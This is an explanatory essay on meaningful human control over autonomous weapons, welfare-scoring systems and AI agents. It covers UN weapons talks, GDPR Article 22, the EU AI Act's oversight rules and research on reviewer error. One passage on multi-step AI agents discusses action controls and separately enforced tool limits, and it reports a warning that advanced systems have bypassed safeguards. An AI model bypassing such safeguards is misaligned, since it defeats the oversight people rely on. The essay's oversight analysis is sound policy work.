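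The conference ended on 21 November with a new mandate for the expert group. The group will develop an instrument during 2027 and 2028 and then recommend whether it should be binding. One campaigner called this "pushing the can down the road for two more years", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). The mandate still goes further than the outcome of the previous review conference. In 2021 governments agreed only to consider proposals during ten days of meetings the next year, according to Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2021). But at the end of 2026 no treaty defines how much control a person must have over an autonomous weapon.

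### Tracking and tracing

Diplomats used the phrase "meaningful human control" for years before anyone developed a detailed theory of it. The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven did so in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). They built on John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's account of moral responsibility, under which people are responsible for an action if it came from a process that is their own and that would have responded to good reasons for acting differently. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven adapted both requirements to systems made up of people and machines.

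Their first condition, tracking, requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts around it. One test is to change a reason and see whether the system's behaviour changes. The invented score fails this test because it flags the claimant even when a hospital stay explains a gap in payments. The wider system could still meet the condition if an officer clears the flag before her payments stop.

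The second condition is tracing. At least one person involved in designing or using the system must understand what it can do and what effects it is likely to have. The same person must understand that others may rightly hold them responsible for those effects. A minister who approves the score without knowing that three flags in four are false doesn't meet this condition. Neither does an engineer who knows the error rate but believes that the agency alone is responsible for the errors.

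Neither condition depends on how close a person is to the machine. A system can remain under meaningful control while running unattended for hours, and having an operator at every screen does not guarantee such control.

The account's main difficulty is deciding whose reasons are relevant. American immigration officers have used a computerised risk assessment since 2013 to help decide whether to detain people awaiting a hearing. According to the think tank Chatham House, researchers found that successive administrations adjusted its variables and weightings to suit their policies. Under the first Trump administration's "no release" policy, the tool in effect lost the option of recommending against detention. It responded very closely to the wishes of the people in charge, but no longer to whether a particular person was dangerous or likely to abscond, which was the point of assessing risk.

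Giulio Mecacci and Santoni de Sio tried to deal with this in 2020 by arranging reasons on a scale from immediate to distant. For example, a driver wants to turn left now, while society wants safe roads. In the invented agency, an officer wants to finish a file, a manager wants savings, and the legislature wants everyone to receive what they are owed. The scale helps designers notice such conflicts, but it doesn't determine which reason should prevail. For a state, human rights law supplies part of the answer, because an official's wish to save money counts only within the limits set by the claimant's rights.

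### Turning the conditions into design properties

In 2022, Luciano Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues turned tracking and tracing into four properties that designers can look for, using self-driving cars and recruitment software as examples. The right-hand column applies these properties to the invented agency.

| Property | What it could mean in the invented agency |
|---|---|
| People define the situations in which the system may operate, on moral as well as technical grounds, and it stays within them | The score doesn't run on records with a hospital stay, and no payment stops because of a score alone |
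| People and the system work from compatible pictures of the task | Officers know that only 24% of flags are right and can see which facts produced each one |
| A person's responsibility matches their ability and authority to control the system | Officers answer for how they handled files they had time to examine, and the manager answers for how many files they received |
| Explicit links connect what the system does to people who know they are responsible for it | The records name the people who set the threshold, approved the payment rule and decided the file |

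These properties help show what was lost in September, when states at the weapons talks removed much of the detail that would have let an outsider check whether human control was meaningful. A commander can't be confident that a weapon will respond to the right reasons unless its behaviour is predictable and reliable, and investigators can't connect an attack to a responsible person if nobody can trace how it came about. The ICRC had said that testing and adequate predictability were essential to making human control meaningful. States did not abandon the idea altogether, since the final text requires that people can understand a weapon's use and expected effects, and it includes measures on responsibility.

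### Controlling a system without deciding each case

Human control and human determination can each exist without the other. A commander who switches on a ship's missile defences and restricts them to fast objects approaching from one direction controls the system without deciding to shoot at any particular missile. Türkiye's reading would permit this arrangement. It works if the commander can predict what will enter the area and anything that fits the description is a lawful target.

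Those assumptions are much safer for some targets than for others. The ICRC wants to restrict autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. It contrasts these with a civilian bus that briefly carries soldiers and then returns to ordinary service. A commander might be right to authorise an attack on the bus in the morning, but the weapon could strike it in the afternoon, when it is full of civilians. The ICRC would also ban autonomous weapons that target people, partly because a soldier can surrender or be wounded after the commander has set the limits.

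An officer can also approve every case while having little control over the decisions. In April 2024 the magazine *+972* reported that the Israeli military had used an AI system called Lavender in Gaza to mark people as suspected militants. Intelligence officers told the magazine that they often spent about 20 seconds on a target before approving a strike, mainly to check that the person was a man. They said they knew that roughly one in ten of the system's identifications was wrong. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants and said its analysts examined targets independently.

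If the officers' account is right, a human approved each target but did not meaningfully determine it. Nobody can establish in 20 seconds whether a man belongs to an armed group, and checking the target's sex could not correct most of the known errors. The commanders had much more power because they could decide whom the system would mark and how much checking each mark received. Their control would be meaningful only if the whole process responded to the legally decisive facts, above all whether the person was a civilian.

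Rules on autonomous weapons would probably not cover such a list. The UN talks concern systems that identify, select and engage targets, and a system that only proposes names leaves the attack to people. Under a distinction the chair drew, a weapon is also not autonomous in the group's sense if military personnel have themselves identified the group of targets, such as a particular formation, but it is if it makes its own selection within a general class.

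The number of strikes alone is weak evidence of the quality of human control. The United States hit more than 1,000 targets in Iran on the first day of the war there, according to Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, a Romanian account of reporting by *The Guardian*. That is an average of about one target every 86 seconds, but planners may have prepared many of the targets long before, and large staffs can examine several at once. An investigator would need to know how long somebody spent on each target and what information they had.

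### Twenty officers and 5,000 flags

Time pressure has the same effect in an office. Suppose the invented agency has 20 officers, each with 50 hours to deal with 250 flagged files, or 12 minutes per file. An officer who gives each file the hour it needs finishes 50 and leaves 200 untouched.

About 190 of each officer's 250 flags are false. If the untouched files are typical, about 152 of them belong to people whose payments are correct. Across the agency, 3,040 people would lose their income because nobody had reached their file. An officer could sort the files first, but at five minutes each, this would take nearly 21 hours and leave time to examine only 29 fully.

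Officers can't solve this problem, however conscientious they are. Their manager can, by flagging 1,000 people instead of 5,000, hiring more staff, or continuing payments until an officer has decided. But the manager doesn't decide individual cases, and the officers responsible for them have almost no control over the scheme. Claimants therefore need both a manager who runs the scheme well and an officer who has time to give their case a proper hearing.

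### AI agents that take many steps

Control is harder to arrange when software acts as well as recommends. An AI agent could read a claimant's record, ask an employer about wages, recalculate the benefit, draft a letter and change the payment. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) distinguishes access control, which limits the data a system can reach, from action control, which also limits what it may infer, which tools it may use and what it may do with them. A welfare agency used to protecting its files may have extensive access controls but no action controls.

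Suppose the invented agency's agent takes 40 steps on each file before an officer looks at the result. If each step is right 99% of the time and errors are independent, the chance of a file with no errors is 0.99 to the power of 40, or about 67%, so about a third of the files would contain at least one mistake. Some mistakes would be harmless and a good agent might correct others, but an officer who sees only the finished letter can't easily tell whether any serious ones remain.

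Approving every step would not solve the problem. With 5,000 files, it would require 200,000 approvals. The 20 officers have 1,000 hours in total, so they would have 18 seconds for each approval, slightly less than the time reported for each target in Gaza.

Human checks make more sense before the steps that are hardest to undo. The agency could require an officer's approval before the agent contacts an employer, since that may reveal that the claimant is under investigation, and before it reduces a payment. For other steps, the agency can set fixed limits. The agent might be allowed to read benefit records but not medical ones, and to draft letters but not send them. Separate software should enforce these limits whenever the agent tries to use a tool. A written instruction to the agent is a weaker safeguard, given the UN human rights chief's warning that advanced systems have bypassed safeguards.

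The agency also needs a record that connects the original data to each inference, action and effect. Darapaneni and colleagues call this decision–action lineage and include an entry for every handoff between agents. The agency can use this record to trace a mistake, but the record alone can't satisfy the tracing condition. If the log runs through 40 steps and three agents without leading to an official who knew what the agents could do and accepted responsibility for using them, the agency lacks control despite having the record.

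### Blame for the nearest person

Organisations can create the appearance of tracing by assigning responsibility to a convenient person at the end of the process. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone", which Yeung used in her Council of Europe report. Elish argued that blaming the operator protects the technology and the organisation behind it, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash.

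One of her examples is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice crystals had blocked the airspeed sensors and the autopilot had disconnected, so the pilots suddenly had to fly by hand. They put the aircraft into a stall and didn't recover. Without denying that the pilots made serious errors, Elish argued that automation had given them little practice at this kind of flying and then returned control to them at an especially difficult moment. Accounts that blame only the pilots leave out the people who designed that arrangement.

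A welfare officer who approves a false flag after 12 minutes is in a similar position. The agency can find the officer's name in the log and call the mistake human error, even though it gave the officer too little time to discover that the flag was false. The third property in the table gives a fairer test by comparing what the person is blamed for with what they could have changed. Under this test, an officer who had an hour, the hospital's letter and the authority to clear the flag, but didn't read the file, still deserves much of the blame.

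In its *Statement on Box V* (2026), Stop Killer Robots told the weapons talks that meaningful responsibility and accountability are possible only with meaningful human control. This claim is too strong for institutions, since a state can owe compensation for a wrongful attack or a stopped benefit even if none of its officials had real control. It is much more convincing for individuals, because it is unfair to punish people for results they could neither foresee nor prevent.

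### Whether the idea is too vague to enforce

Critics object that any organisation can describe its own control as meaningful. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) make this complaint in *Humanwashing* about a related phrase, "human in the loop". In engineering, a control loop carries information from sensors to a controller and instructions back to the machine, so a person in the loop can change what the machine does. In everyday speech, keeping colleagues in the loop means sending them information, usually without expecting them to act. An agency can use the phrase in its everyday sense and let the public assume the engineering one. Wilson and colleagues compare this to greenwashing, in which companies exaggerate how much they do for the environment.

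The weapons talks strengthen the objection. If each state decides what form control should take, as Russia wants, a government could describe a 20-second approval as human control without breaking any agreed rule. Austria warned the preparatory meeting in September about a "myriad of national approaches and interpretations" that could undermine international law.

Defenders can reply that law uses many open terms, such as "reasonable" and "proportionate", which people make enforceable by working out what they require in a particular setting. The ICRC does this for weapons by proposing to ban the targeting of people, limit targets to objects that are military by nature, and require tests in realistic and varied conditions. For asylum decisions, Chatham House sets conditions similar to those that enable an official to decide otherwise, and specifies that some of the official's information should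 come from sources other than the AI. It adds that a human in the loop may be a poor safeguard in many asylum systems, whatever the rules, because those systems lack money and training and face political pressure.

The reply rebuts the charge that the concept is empty, but it leaves open who writes the detailed conditions. An agency that writes its own conditions will be tempted to choose ones it already meets. The conditions also have to cover the whole arrangement, because a minimum time per file would achieve little if officers had no power to clear a flag. For the invented agency, a regulator could require that payments continue until an officer decides, that no officer receives more than 50 flags in 50 hours of work, and that a named manager suspends the score if false flags exceed a set level. An outsider could check each of these from payment records, staff rotas and the agency's log.

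## When the law counts a human as having decided

A French law of 1978 banned administrative and private decisions that judged a person's behaviour solely by an automated profile. The European Union adopted a similar rule in 1995 and kept it in the GDPR, its data protection law, which has applied since 2018. Because of the word "solely", these bans don't apply if a person took a real part in the decision. Lawyers call this human intervention, and regulators and courts have had to work out how large the person's part must be.

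### Article 22 of the GDPR

Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Stopping a benefit has legal effects. Software that rejects a job application before anyone reads it may not change the applicant's legal position, but it still has a significant effect.

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, said in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) that this right is a ban, so an agency can break it even if nobody complains. Lawyers usually call the case SCHUFA, after the German credit agency involved.

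An organisation may still automate the decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. A welfare agency can hardly rely on a contract, because it pays benefits under a statute. Consent is doubtful too, since someone who needs the money for rent isn't free to refuse. That leaves legislation, and the GDPR's preamble mentions monitoring fraud and tax evasion as something a law may authorise.

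When an exception applies, people can still ask for human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. Article 22 lists these three rights only for decisions that rely on a contract or consent. A law that authorises automated decisions must contain "suitable measures" to protect people, which could have meant weaker protection. In SCHUFA, the CJEU held that these measures must include at least the same three rights, as well as sound statistical methods and steps to prevent errors and discrimination.

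The rule is stricter for sensitive data, such as health data. An agency may base an automated decision on such data only if the person explicitly consents or a law that serves a substantial public interest allows it. This stricter rule would apply to the hypothetical welfare agency if its score used claimants' disability status.

Article 22 may soon change. The European Commission proposed rewriting it in a bill separate from the one that delayed parts of the AI Act. The campaign group EDRi reported in *The Digital Omnibus* that an early draft by national governments had dropped the proposal. A draft from May kept a rewritten Article 22 but restored the phrase "right not to be subject", and with it the ban, according to Barczentewicz's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026), a commentary critical of Europe's data regulators. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026)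 reports that the governments agreed their position on 21 October. The European Parliament had not yet adopted its own, The Paypers reported in *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use* (2026), so the existing wording still applied.

### When a score is already the decision

SCHUFA sells lenders scores that predict whether a person will repay. A lender refused a loan to OQ, the woman who brought the case, after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. When she asked about her data, SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also said that the lenders, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

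The CJEU disagreed and held that "decision" is broad enough to cover a calculated probability. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA had produced the score automatically. The remaining condition was a significant effect on the person scored, and the referring German court had found that banks almost always refused a loan when the score was low. The CJEU concluded that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it.

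The court also wanted to close a loophole. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA could escape Article 22 by claiming that it merely prepared decisions for others. OQ would then have had no right to an explanation from SCHUFA, and the bank couldn't have given her one because it didn't know how the score worked. The CJEU left the German court to confirm that the score had played a determining role and to decide whether an exception applied, as MediaLaws' *The Schufa ruling* explains.

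In the original version of the invented agency example, Article 22 applies even without the SCHUFA ruling, because payments stop when the system flags someone. An officer who clears the flag three weeks later has corrected the decision but took no part in making it. The agency would be breaking the law unless legislation authorised the scheme and protected claimants.

SCHUFA matters for the revised version, in which payments continue until an officer decides. Suppose again that officers clear 80% of the false flags and 20% of the correct ones. They stop payments in 1,720 of the 5,000 flagged cases, or 34%, so the flag doesn't determine the outcome. If they stopped payments in 4,750 cases, or 95%, the flag would look much more like a SCHUFA score.

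A welfare office that runs its own score could escape Article 22 by describing the step that determines the outcome as preparation. The agency could object that SCHUFA involved two organisations, while the office can explain its own score, but this answers only part of the court's reasoning.

The law is less clear when a flag leads only to an investigation. The Dutch government faced this problem with tools that select tax returns and benefit applications for checking. After advice from the state's lawyers in March 2024, it asked the Dutch data protection authority to interpret the law. The authority replied in *Advies artikel 22 AVG en geautomatiseerde selectie-instrumenten* (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, 2024). A member of parliament then asked whether the EU interpreted the law more strictly than the authority did (Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid, *Verwerking en bescherming persoonsgegevens*,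 2025). The legal effect of a flag probably depends largely on what happens to the claimant during the investigation. A check that nobody notices has little effect, but one that delays a first payment by two months can be as harmful as a refusal.

### A person must review every passenger match

The CJEU had already examined a government system in June 2022, in *Ligue des droits humains*, a Belgian case about airline passengers. Under an EU directive, airlines send booking data to national police units, which compare it with databases and with criteria meant to pick out terrorists and serious criminals. The directive requires a person to review each match before the authorities act on it. Evidence before the court showed the need for this review, since reviewers in 2018 and 2019 found that the system had wrongly identified at least five of every six people it matched. That makes it less precise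 than the invented welfare score.

The court upheld the directive but interpreted it strictly. States must give reviewers clear and objective criteria for judging a match, and must keep records so that others can check the reviewers' work. If the reviewer and the system disagree, the authorities must prefer the reviewer's result. The court also ruled out machine learning systems that change their own criteria or weightings without human involvement. One reason was that it might be impossible to explain why such a system had matched a passenger, who would then struggle to challenge the result in court.

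The ruling interprets the passenger data directive, so it doesn't directly bind a welfare agency. It is still a better model than Article 22 for protecting people from false flags, because the review must take place whether or not the passenger asks for it. Under Article 22, a law can let the system decide and leave people to ask for human intervention afterwards.

### What regulators expect of the reviewer

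Europe's data protection authorities set out the basic test in joint guidelines, which they revised in February 2018. An organisation can't avoid Article 22 by fabricating human involvement. If staff routinely apply an automated profile without any real influence on the result, the decision is still solely automated. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data.

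This test covers authority, competence and information, three of the five conditions that let an official depart from the system's suggestion. It omits time and freedom from penalty, so an officer with full legal powers but only 12 minutes per file might seem to pass.

The Dutch authority tried to give organisations more detailed help in its draft guidance, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), which drew on the joint guidelines, academic research, some court decisions and its staff's experience. Digital Policy Alert's *Data Protection Authority closes consultation on tools for meaningful human intervention* lists chapters on human factors, technology and design, process, and governance in the draft. The authority published the final version on 23 July 2025. Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention*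 notes that reviewers must consider all relevant factors, including those the algorithm didn't use.

That last requirement matters for the invented agency because the hospital letter isn't in its records. An officer who carefully rechecks the payment records will find the same gap that the score reflected and may wrongly confirm the flag. The other headings raise further questions for the agency, such as whether its screens show a red warning before any facts, or whether it asks officers to review a flag only after the payment has stopped.

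PPC Land's *Dutch regulator publishes responses on human oversight in AI decision making* reports that some organisations commenting on the draft described certain algorithms as virtually impossible to follow, and that several asked what legal status the guidance would have. A reviewer would be unable to judge the result of such an algorithm, which is a reason not to use one for decisions that require human intervention. The guidance shows how a regulator is likely to interpret the law, but a court can disagree.

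### Whether the law rewards token signatures

Critics say that testing whether a decision was solely automated gives organisations the wrong incentive. An agency that openly automates its decisions needs a law to authorise them, and must tell people about the automation, explain it and offer human intervention. An agency that pays someone to sign each decision may avoid these requirements, even though the signature costs little and gives the claimant no more protection.

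Courts can examine whether a person who signed off on a decision had a real part in making it. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered the cases of Uber drivers whose accounts the company had closed after its software detected signs of fraud. Uber said its staff had reviewed the cases. The court held that Uber had not shown that the staff's role was much more than symbolic. Uber had not explained what qualifications and knowledge the staff had, and nobody had discussed the suspicions with the drivers in person.

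The court was right to expect Uber to provide the evidence, because a driver or a benefit claimant can't know how long a reviewer spent on a file. The GDPR supports this approach by requiring organisations to be able to show that they process data lawfully. If the invented agency claims that its officers decide, it should have to produce records of what they examined and how often they cleared a flag.

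SCHUFA deals with token signatures differently, by treating the score as the decision if people almost always follow it. But how often officials agree with a system is ambiguous evidence. In the invented example, only 1,200 of the 5,000 flags are right, so officers who confirm 95% of them must be stopping payments to at least 3,550 people whom the agency is paying correctly. If 95% of the flags were right, officers who never made a mistake would also confirm 95%. A court that looked only at the agreement rate would treat careless and excellent officers alike. An agency could also lower its agreement rate to look better by giving officers a quota of flags to reject, which would take no more thought than confirming them all.

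These replies only partly answer the criticism. Before anyone examines the agency's records, a claimant still has to suspect that the signature was a formality and find a lawyer or regulator willing to pursue the case. Legislators can remove much of the incentive for such signatures by basing duties on a system's influence on a decision, whether or not a person signs. Canada's directive already does part of this by requiring a person to make the decision whenever the likely impact is high.

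### Oversight under the AI Act

The EU AI Act's rules on human oversight apply whether or not a decision is solely automated. Under Article 14, the company that develops a high-risk system must design it so that people can oversee it effectively. The system must let the people assigned to this work, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, do five things:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it behaves abnormally;
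- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output against other evidence or to stop looking for such evidence;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system in a particular case, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt the system with a stop button or a similar procedure.

Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must also choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and must support them. A stricter rule applies to systems that remotely identify people from their faces or other physical features. At least two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although legislators can exempt police, migration, border and asylum authorities if they consider the two-person check disproportionate.

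On automation bias, Article 14 requires only that overseers be able to "remain aware" of the tendency, not that they resist it. The supplier of the invented score could put a warning on the screen and a paragraph in the manual, but an officer who read both would still find it hard to resist the bias with 250 files to finish. The power to override is more useful, but Article 14 doesn't require anyone to consider using it in each case. Because a system can meet Article 14's requirements while nobody looks at an individual claimant, Article 14 can't replace Article 22.

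Articles 14 and 26 follow the same delayed timetable as the duty to assess impacts. They apply from 2 December 2027, but public authorities have until August 2030 to bring their existing systems into compliance.

*Article 86* of the EU AI Act gives a person the right to a clear and meaningful explanation of an AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right applies if the decision rests on the output of a listed high-risk system, has legal or similarly significant effects, and, in the person's view, harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. It covers the revised version of the hypothetical agency, in which an officer decides with the help of the flag. Its main advantage over Article 22 of the GDPR is that an agency can't avoid it by adding a token human signature.

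The right in Article 86 was due to apply from 2 August 2026, and the amending law on EUR-Lex doesn't list it among the parts it delays, so on paper it already applies. But the law did delay the section that determines which systems are high-risk, and the Act as a whole mostly exempts systems that were in use before the new date. An agency could therefore argue that the right doesn't yet cover any system. That argument is fairly strong for a system already in use, but it no longer holds for one that an agency starts using after the high-risk rules apply.

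Article 86 doesn't include a right to have anyone reconsider the decision. It also doesn't apply where EU or national law makes an exception, or where EU law already provides the same right. A claimant could learn from the explanation that the flag was wrong, but would need another law to get the payment back.

### The British alternative

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, but replaced Article 22 through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. The new rules have applied since February 2026. They largely reverse the old default by generally allowing solely automated decisions if the organisation has a lawful basis for using the data and offers safeguards. It must tell people about such decisions and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The older restrictions remain for decisions that use sensitive data.

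If the invented agency were British and used no sensitive data, it would no longer need a law that specifically authorised automated decisions. Data protection law would allow it to stop payments when its system flagged a case and offer an officer's help afterwards. If it used disability status, it would still need explicit consent or a law serving a substantial public interest. Its duties under equality and benefit law would apply either way.

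Under the Act, a decision counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it, so a token signature is not enough. Anyone judging whether involvement is meaningful must consider how far the decision relies on profiling. This definition puts into legislation what EU regulators have so far said only in guidance. But the Act also lets a minister specify by regulation that human involvement is or is not meaningful in particular kinds of case. A government under pressure to cut staff could use that power to declare a quick check sufficient, though Parliament would have to approve the regulations.

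The argument for the British approach is convincing for a decision like a parking permit. The old rule obliged organisations to find an exception even for harmless automated decisions, and people may care more about getting a mistake corrected than about who made it. The argument is much less convincing for a benefit that pays the rent, because the British safeguards mostly help people after the decision, and only if they ask.

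The EU could also delegate more of the definition, but to the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators. According to Barczentewicz, the governments' May draft would have the Board specify criteria for decisions under Article 22. He objects that the regulators would then both define and enforce the rules. For government systems, a regulator is still a safer choice than a minister, who may run the department that wants to automate.

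### What an explanation has to contain

People can't contest a decision effectively if they don't know how the system reached it. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (February 2025), the CJEU used this reasoning to settle a long argument over whether the GDPR contains a right to an explanation. A mobile phone company had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit assessment. The credit company told her it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". The information she received suggested she was creditworthy, although the phone company had refused her because she supposedly wasn't.

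The court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the company had actually applied to her data. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, and the company can't refuse to give one because the system is complex. Handing over an algorithm or describing every step in detail isn't enough, because hardly anyone could use the answer. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how much the result would have changed with different personal data.

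The invented agency could write to the disabled claimant: "The system would not have flagged you if your payments had continued without a break in March." She would know at once that her hospital stay was the reason and which document to send. But she wouldn't learn that the system falsely flags disabled people more often than others.

Companies and agencies often object that explaining a decision would reveal trade secrets or help fraudsters. The CJEU held that a company claiming secrecy must show the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. It rejected an Austrian rule that generally denied access whenever a trade secret was at stake. In the passenger data case, it held that when a decision is challenged in court, the judge must be able to examine all the grounds and evidence, including the system's criteria, and so must the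 passenger unless state security is at risk.

The GDPR guarantees this explanation for decisions that fall under Article 22. If an officer really makes the decision, the claimant may instead have to rely on Article 86 of the AI Act or on public authorities' ordinary duty to give reasons. Courts therefore have another reason to examine claims of human involvement closely.

### Review before the decision and appeal after it

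A claimant can have a chance to answer before payments stop, a right to appeal afterwards, or both. The table shows what each would need in the invented agency.

| Claimant's need (invented example) | Review before payments stop | Appeal after the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | A letter saying that a system flagged the record, with time to reply | A letter stating the decision, the deadline and where to appeal |
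| Reasons | The fact that caused suspicion, such as the break in payments | Why the officer rejected the claimant's answer, and under which rule |
| Evidence | The payment record, so that the claimant can correct it | The full file, including the officer's notes and the score's role |
| Power to reverse | An officer who can clear the flag | An independent tribunal that can restore the benefit and order back payment |
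| Protection in the meantime | Payments continue | Payments continue, or the tribunal can quickly order the agency to resume them |

The US Supreme Court has required a hearing before the government stops some benefits, but not others. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), it held that New York City had to give welfare recipients a hearing before ending their payments, because someone wrongly cut off might have nothing to live on while waiting. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), it allowed the government to stop disability benefits before a full hearing, although claimants at the time waited more than a year for a final decision. It reasoned that these benefits didn't depend on financial need, that the decisions rested largely on medical reports, and that a successful claimant would receive back payment.

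*Mathews* also set out a general test, under which a court weighs the importance of the interest to the person, the risk of error under the existing procedure and how much another safeguard would reduce it, and the cost of that safeguard to the government. The invented agency would do badly on this test. The money may pay a claimant's rent, 76% of the flags are false, and waiting six weeks while officers hear from people would cost at most €216,000 in overpayments plus the officers' time. The test might allow an agency to stop payments before hearing from claimants if its flags were nearly always right and claimants had other income.

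An appeal can come too late even if it succeeds. In January 2007 France deported a Brazilian man from French Guiana less than an hour after he had asked a court to suspend his removal. A court later found the deportation order unlawful. In *De Souza Ribeiro v France* (2012), the European Court of Human Rights held that France had denied him an effective remedy for the interference with his family life, because no judge had been able to examine his case before his removal. If a removal could expose someone to torture, the European Court requires that an appeal automatically suspend it.

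The person who hears the appeal also needs the power to correct the mistake. If a court finds only that an agency broke Article 22, the natural result is a new decision with proper human intervention, in which the officer may lawfully reach the same conclusion. The GDPR lets people claim compensation for harm from unlawful processing, but a claimant who wants her benefit restored usually needs a tribunal that can decide whether she was entitled to it. A complaint to the regulator that enforces the AI Act won't restore the benefit either, because that regulator supervises AI systems and doesn't award benefits.

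Appeals also help only the people who make them. Suppose the invented agency abolished its officers' review and offered an appeal to everyone whose payments had stopped. If one in ten of the 3,800 wrongly flagged people appealed and every appeal succeeded, 380 would get their money back and 3,420 would not. Some of the rest would be too ill to appeal, and others would assume the computer was right. To reach them, the agency would have to search its logs after each successful appeal for other people affected by the same fault.

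## Whether officials catch the errors of the systems they use

Laws that require a person to take part in a decision assume that the person will notice when the system is wrong. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) examined 41 laws, bills, policy documents and manuals and compared this assumption with research on how people use such systems. He concluded that people can't reliably do what these texts require. He also argued that the requirement does harm, because governments use it to justify systems they should have improved or rejected. Researchers have since tested officials, other professionals and volunteers, with mixed results.

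### Green's case against relying on reviewers

Green uses "human oversight" more narrowly than most people do, to mean a person's judgment about a particular output, such as a judge's decision whether to follow a risk score. Twenty of the 41 texts he examines restrict solely automated decisions, and an agency can get around such a rule with a token signature. Other texts rely on officials' discretion to depart from the system's advice.

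According to Green, officials often use that discretion badly. Judges in several American jurisdictions frequently overrode recommendations to release defendants, and they often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. London police, by contrast, trusted live facial recognition too much. In the 2019 study behind this example, Pete Fussey and Daragh Murray counted 42 matches during police trials. Officers judged 26 of them credible, but only eight proved correct.

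The most demanding texts require "meaningful" oversight, which means officials must be able to override the system, understand how it works and consider all the relevant information. Green answers that judges can already override risk scores, and that explanations can make people trust wrong advice more. People also give extra weight to whatever a system highlights, often without realising it. In simulated cases, judges, law students and other volunteers who saw risk scores gave more weight to risk and less to everything else.

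He also has a general reason to expect officials to miss errors. An agency usually adopts a system because it predicts better than the staff do, then asks the same staff to find its mistakes. This argument is strongest when officials see only the facts that the system used. In the invented welfare agency, an officer who has the claimant's hospital letter can see that this flag is wrong, even if the score predicts better than the officer in general.

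Green also argues that a rule requiring human review gives the people who chose an unreliable system somebody else to blame, when they should answer for it themselves. For example, Detroit police arrested a Black man after their facial recognition software produced a false match. The police chief, who had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time, blamed "sloppy" investigative work. The companies that made the software also blamed its users.

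This second point would hold even if reviewers were excellent, since careful checking can't make an unlawful surveillance system lawful. Whether reviewers fail is a separate question that depends on how often they correct mistakes and how often they make new ones.

### When review reduces errors

Let *e* be the share of a system's outputs that are wrong, *c* the chance that a reviewer corrects a wrong output, and *s* the chance that the reviewer spoils a right one. After review, the error rate is:

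*e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*s*

The final error rate includes both the errors that the reviewer misses and the errors that the reviewer adds. Suppose a system is wrong 10% of the time, and its reviewer corrects 30% of the wrong outputs and spoils 5% of the right ones. The final error rate is 7% plus 4.5%, or 11.5%, which is worse than the 10% without review. The table shows what the same reviewer would do to 10,000 outputs from better and worse systems.

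| System's error rate | Errors before review | Errors corrected | Errors added | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 500 | 150 | 475 | 825 |
| 10% | 1,000 | 300 | 450 | 1,150 |
| 20% | 2,000 | 600 | 400 | 1,800 |
| 40% | 4,000 | 1,200 | 300 | 3,100 |

As with the invented agency's flagged files, review helps only if it corrects more mistakes than it adds. This requires *e* to be greater than *s*/(*s* + *c*), so for this reviewer the system has to be wrong more than about 14% of the time. At an error rate of 10%, an agency that counted only corrections would report 300 successes and miss the 450 new mistakes.

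The formula treats *c* and *s* as fixed, but they can change with the system. If errors become rare, reviewers may stop looking for them, so *c* falls while the margin for new mistakes shrinks. The formula also covers only the outputs that somebody reviews. In the invented agency, officers who examine flagged files can't find any of the 800 overpaid people whom the score didn't flag.

### Trials in child protection

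The best evidence against Green's pessimism comes from child protection, where staff must decide quickly which reported families to investigate. Grimon and Mills (*Better Together?*, 2026) ran a randomised trial in a large Colorado county from November 2020 to March 2022, covering 4,681 children named in 2,832 reports of suspected abuse or neglect. Teams of about five social workers discussed each report and sent an investigator in about 30% of cases.

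For some families, chosen at random, the team could also consult a score from 1 to 20. The score estimated how likely a child was to enter foster care within two years, based mainly on the family's past contact with child protection. It did not take the new allegation into account. Workers were free to ignore the score, but they wrote it down in at least 73% of the cases where they could see it.

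The researchers then matched the children to statewide hospital records. Children in the group with scores had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injury than the control group. The p-value was 0.068, which means that if the score had no effect, a difference at least this large would arise by chance about 7% of the time. Researchers usually want that probability to be below 5%.

A combined index of six kinds of hospital visit associated with maltreatment improved by 0.05 standard deviations (p = 0.046). Grimon and Mills had chosen the six measures in advance but not the way they combined them, so this result also calls for some caution. All six measures moved in the same direction, which gives the result some support.

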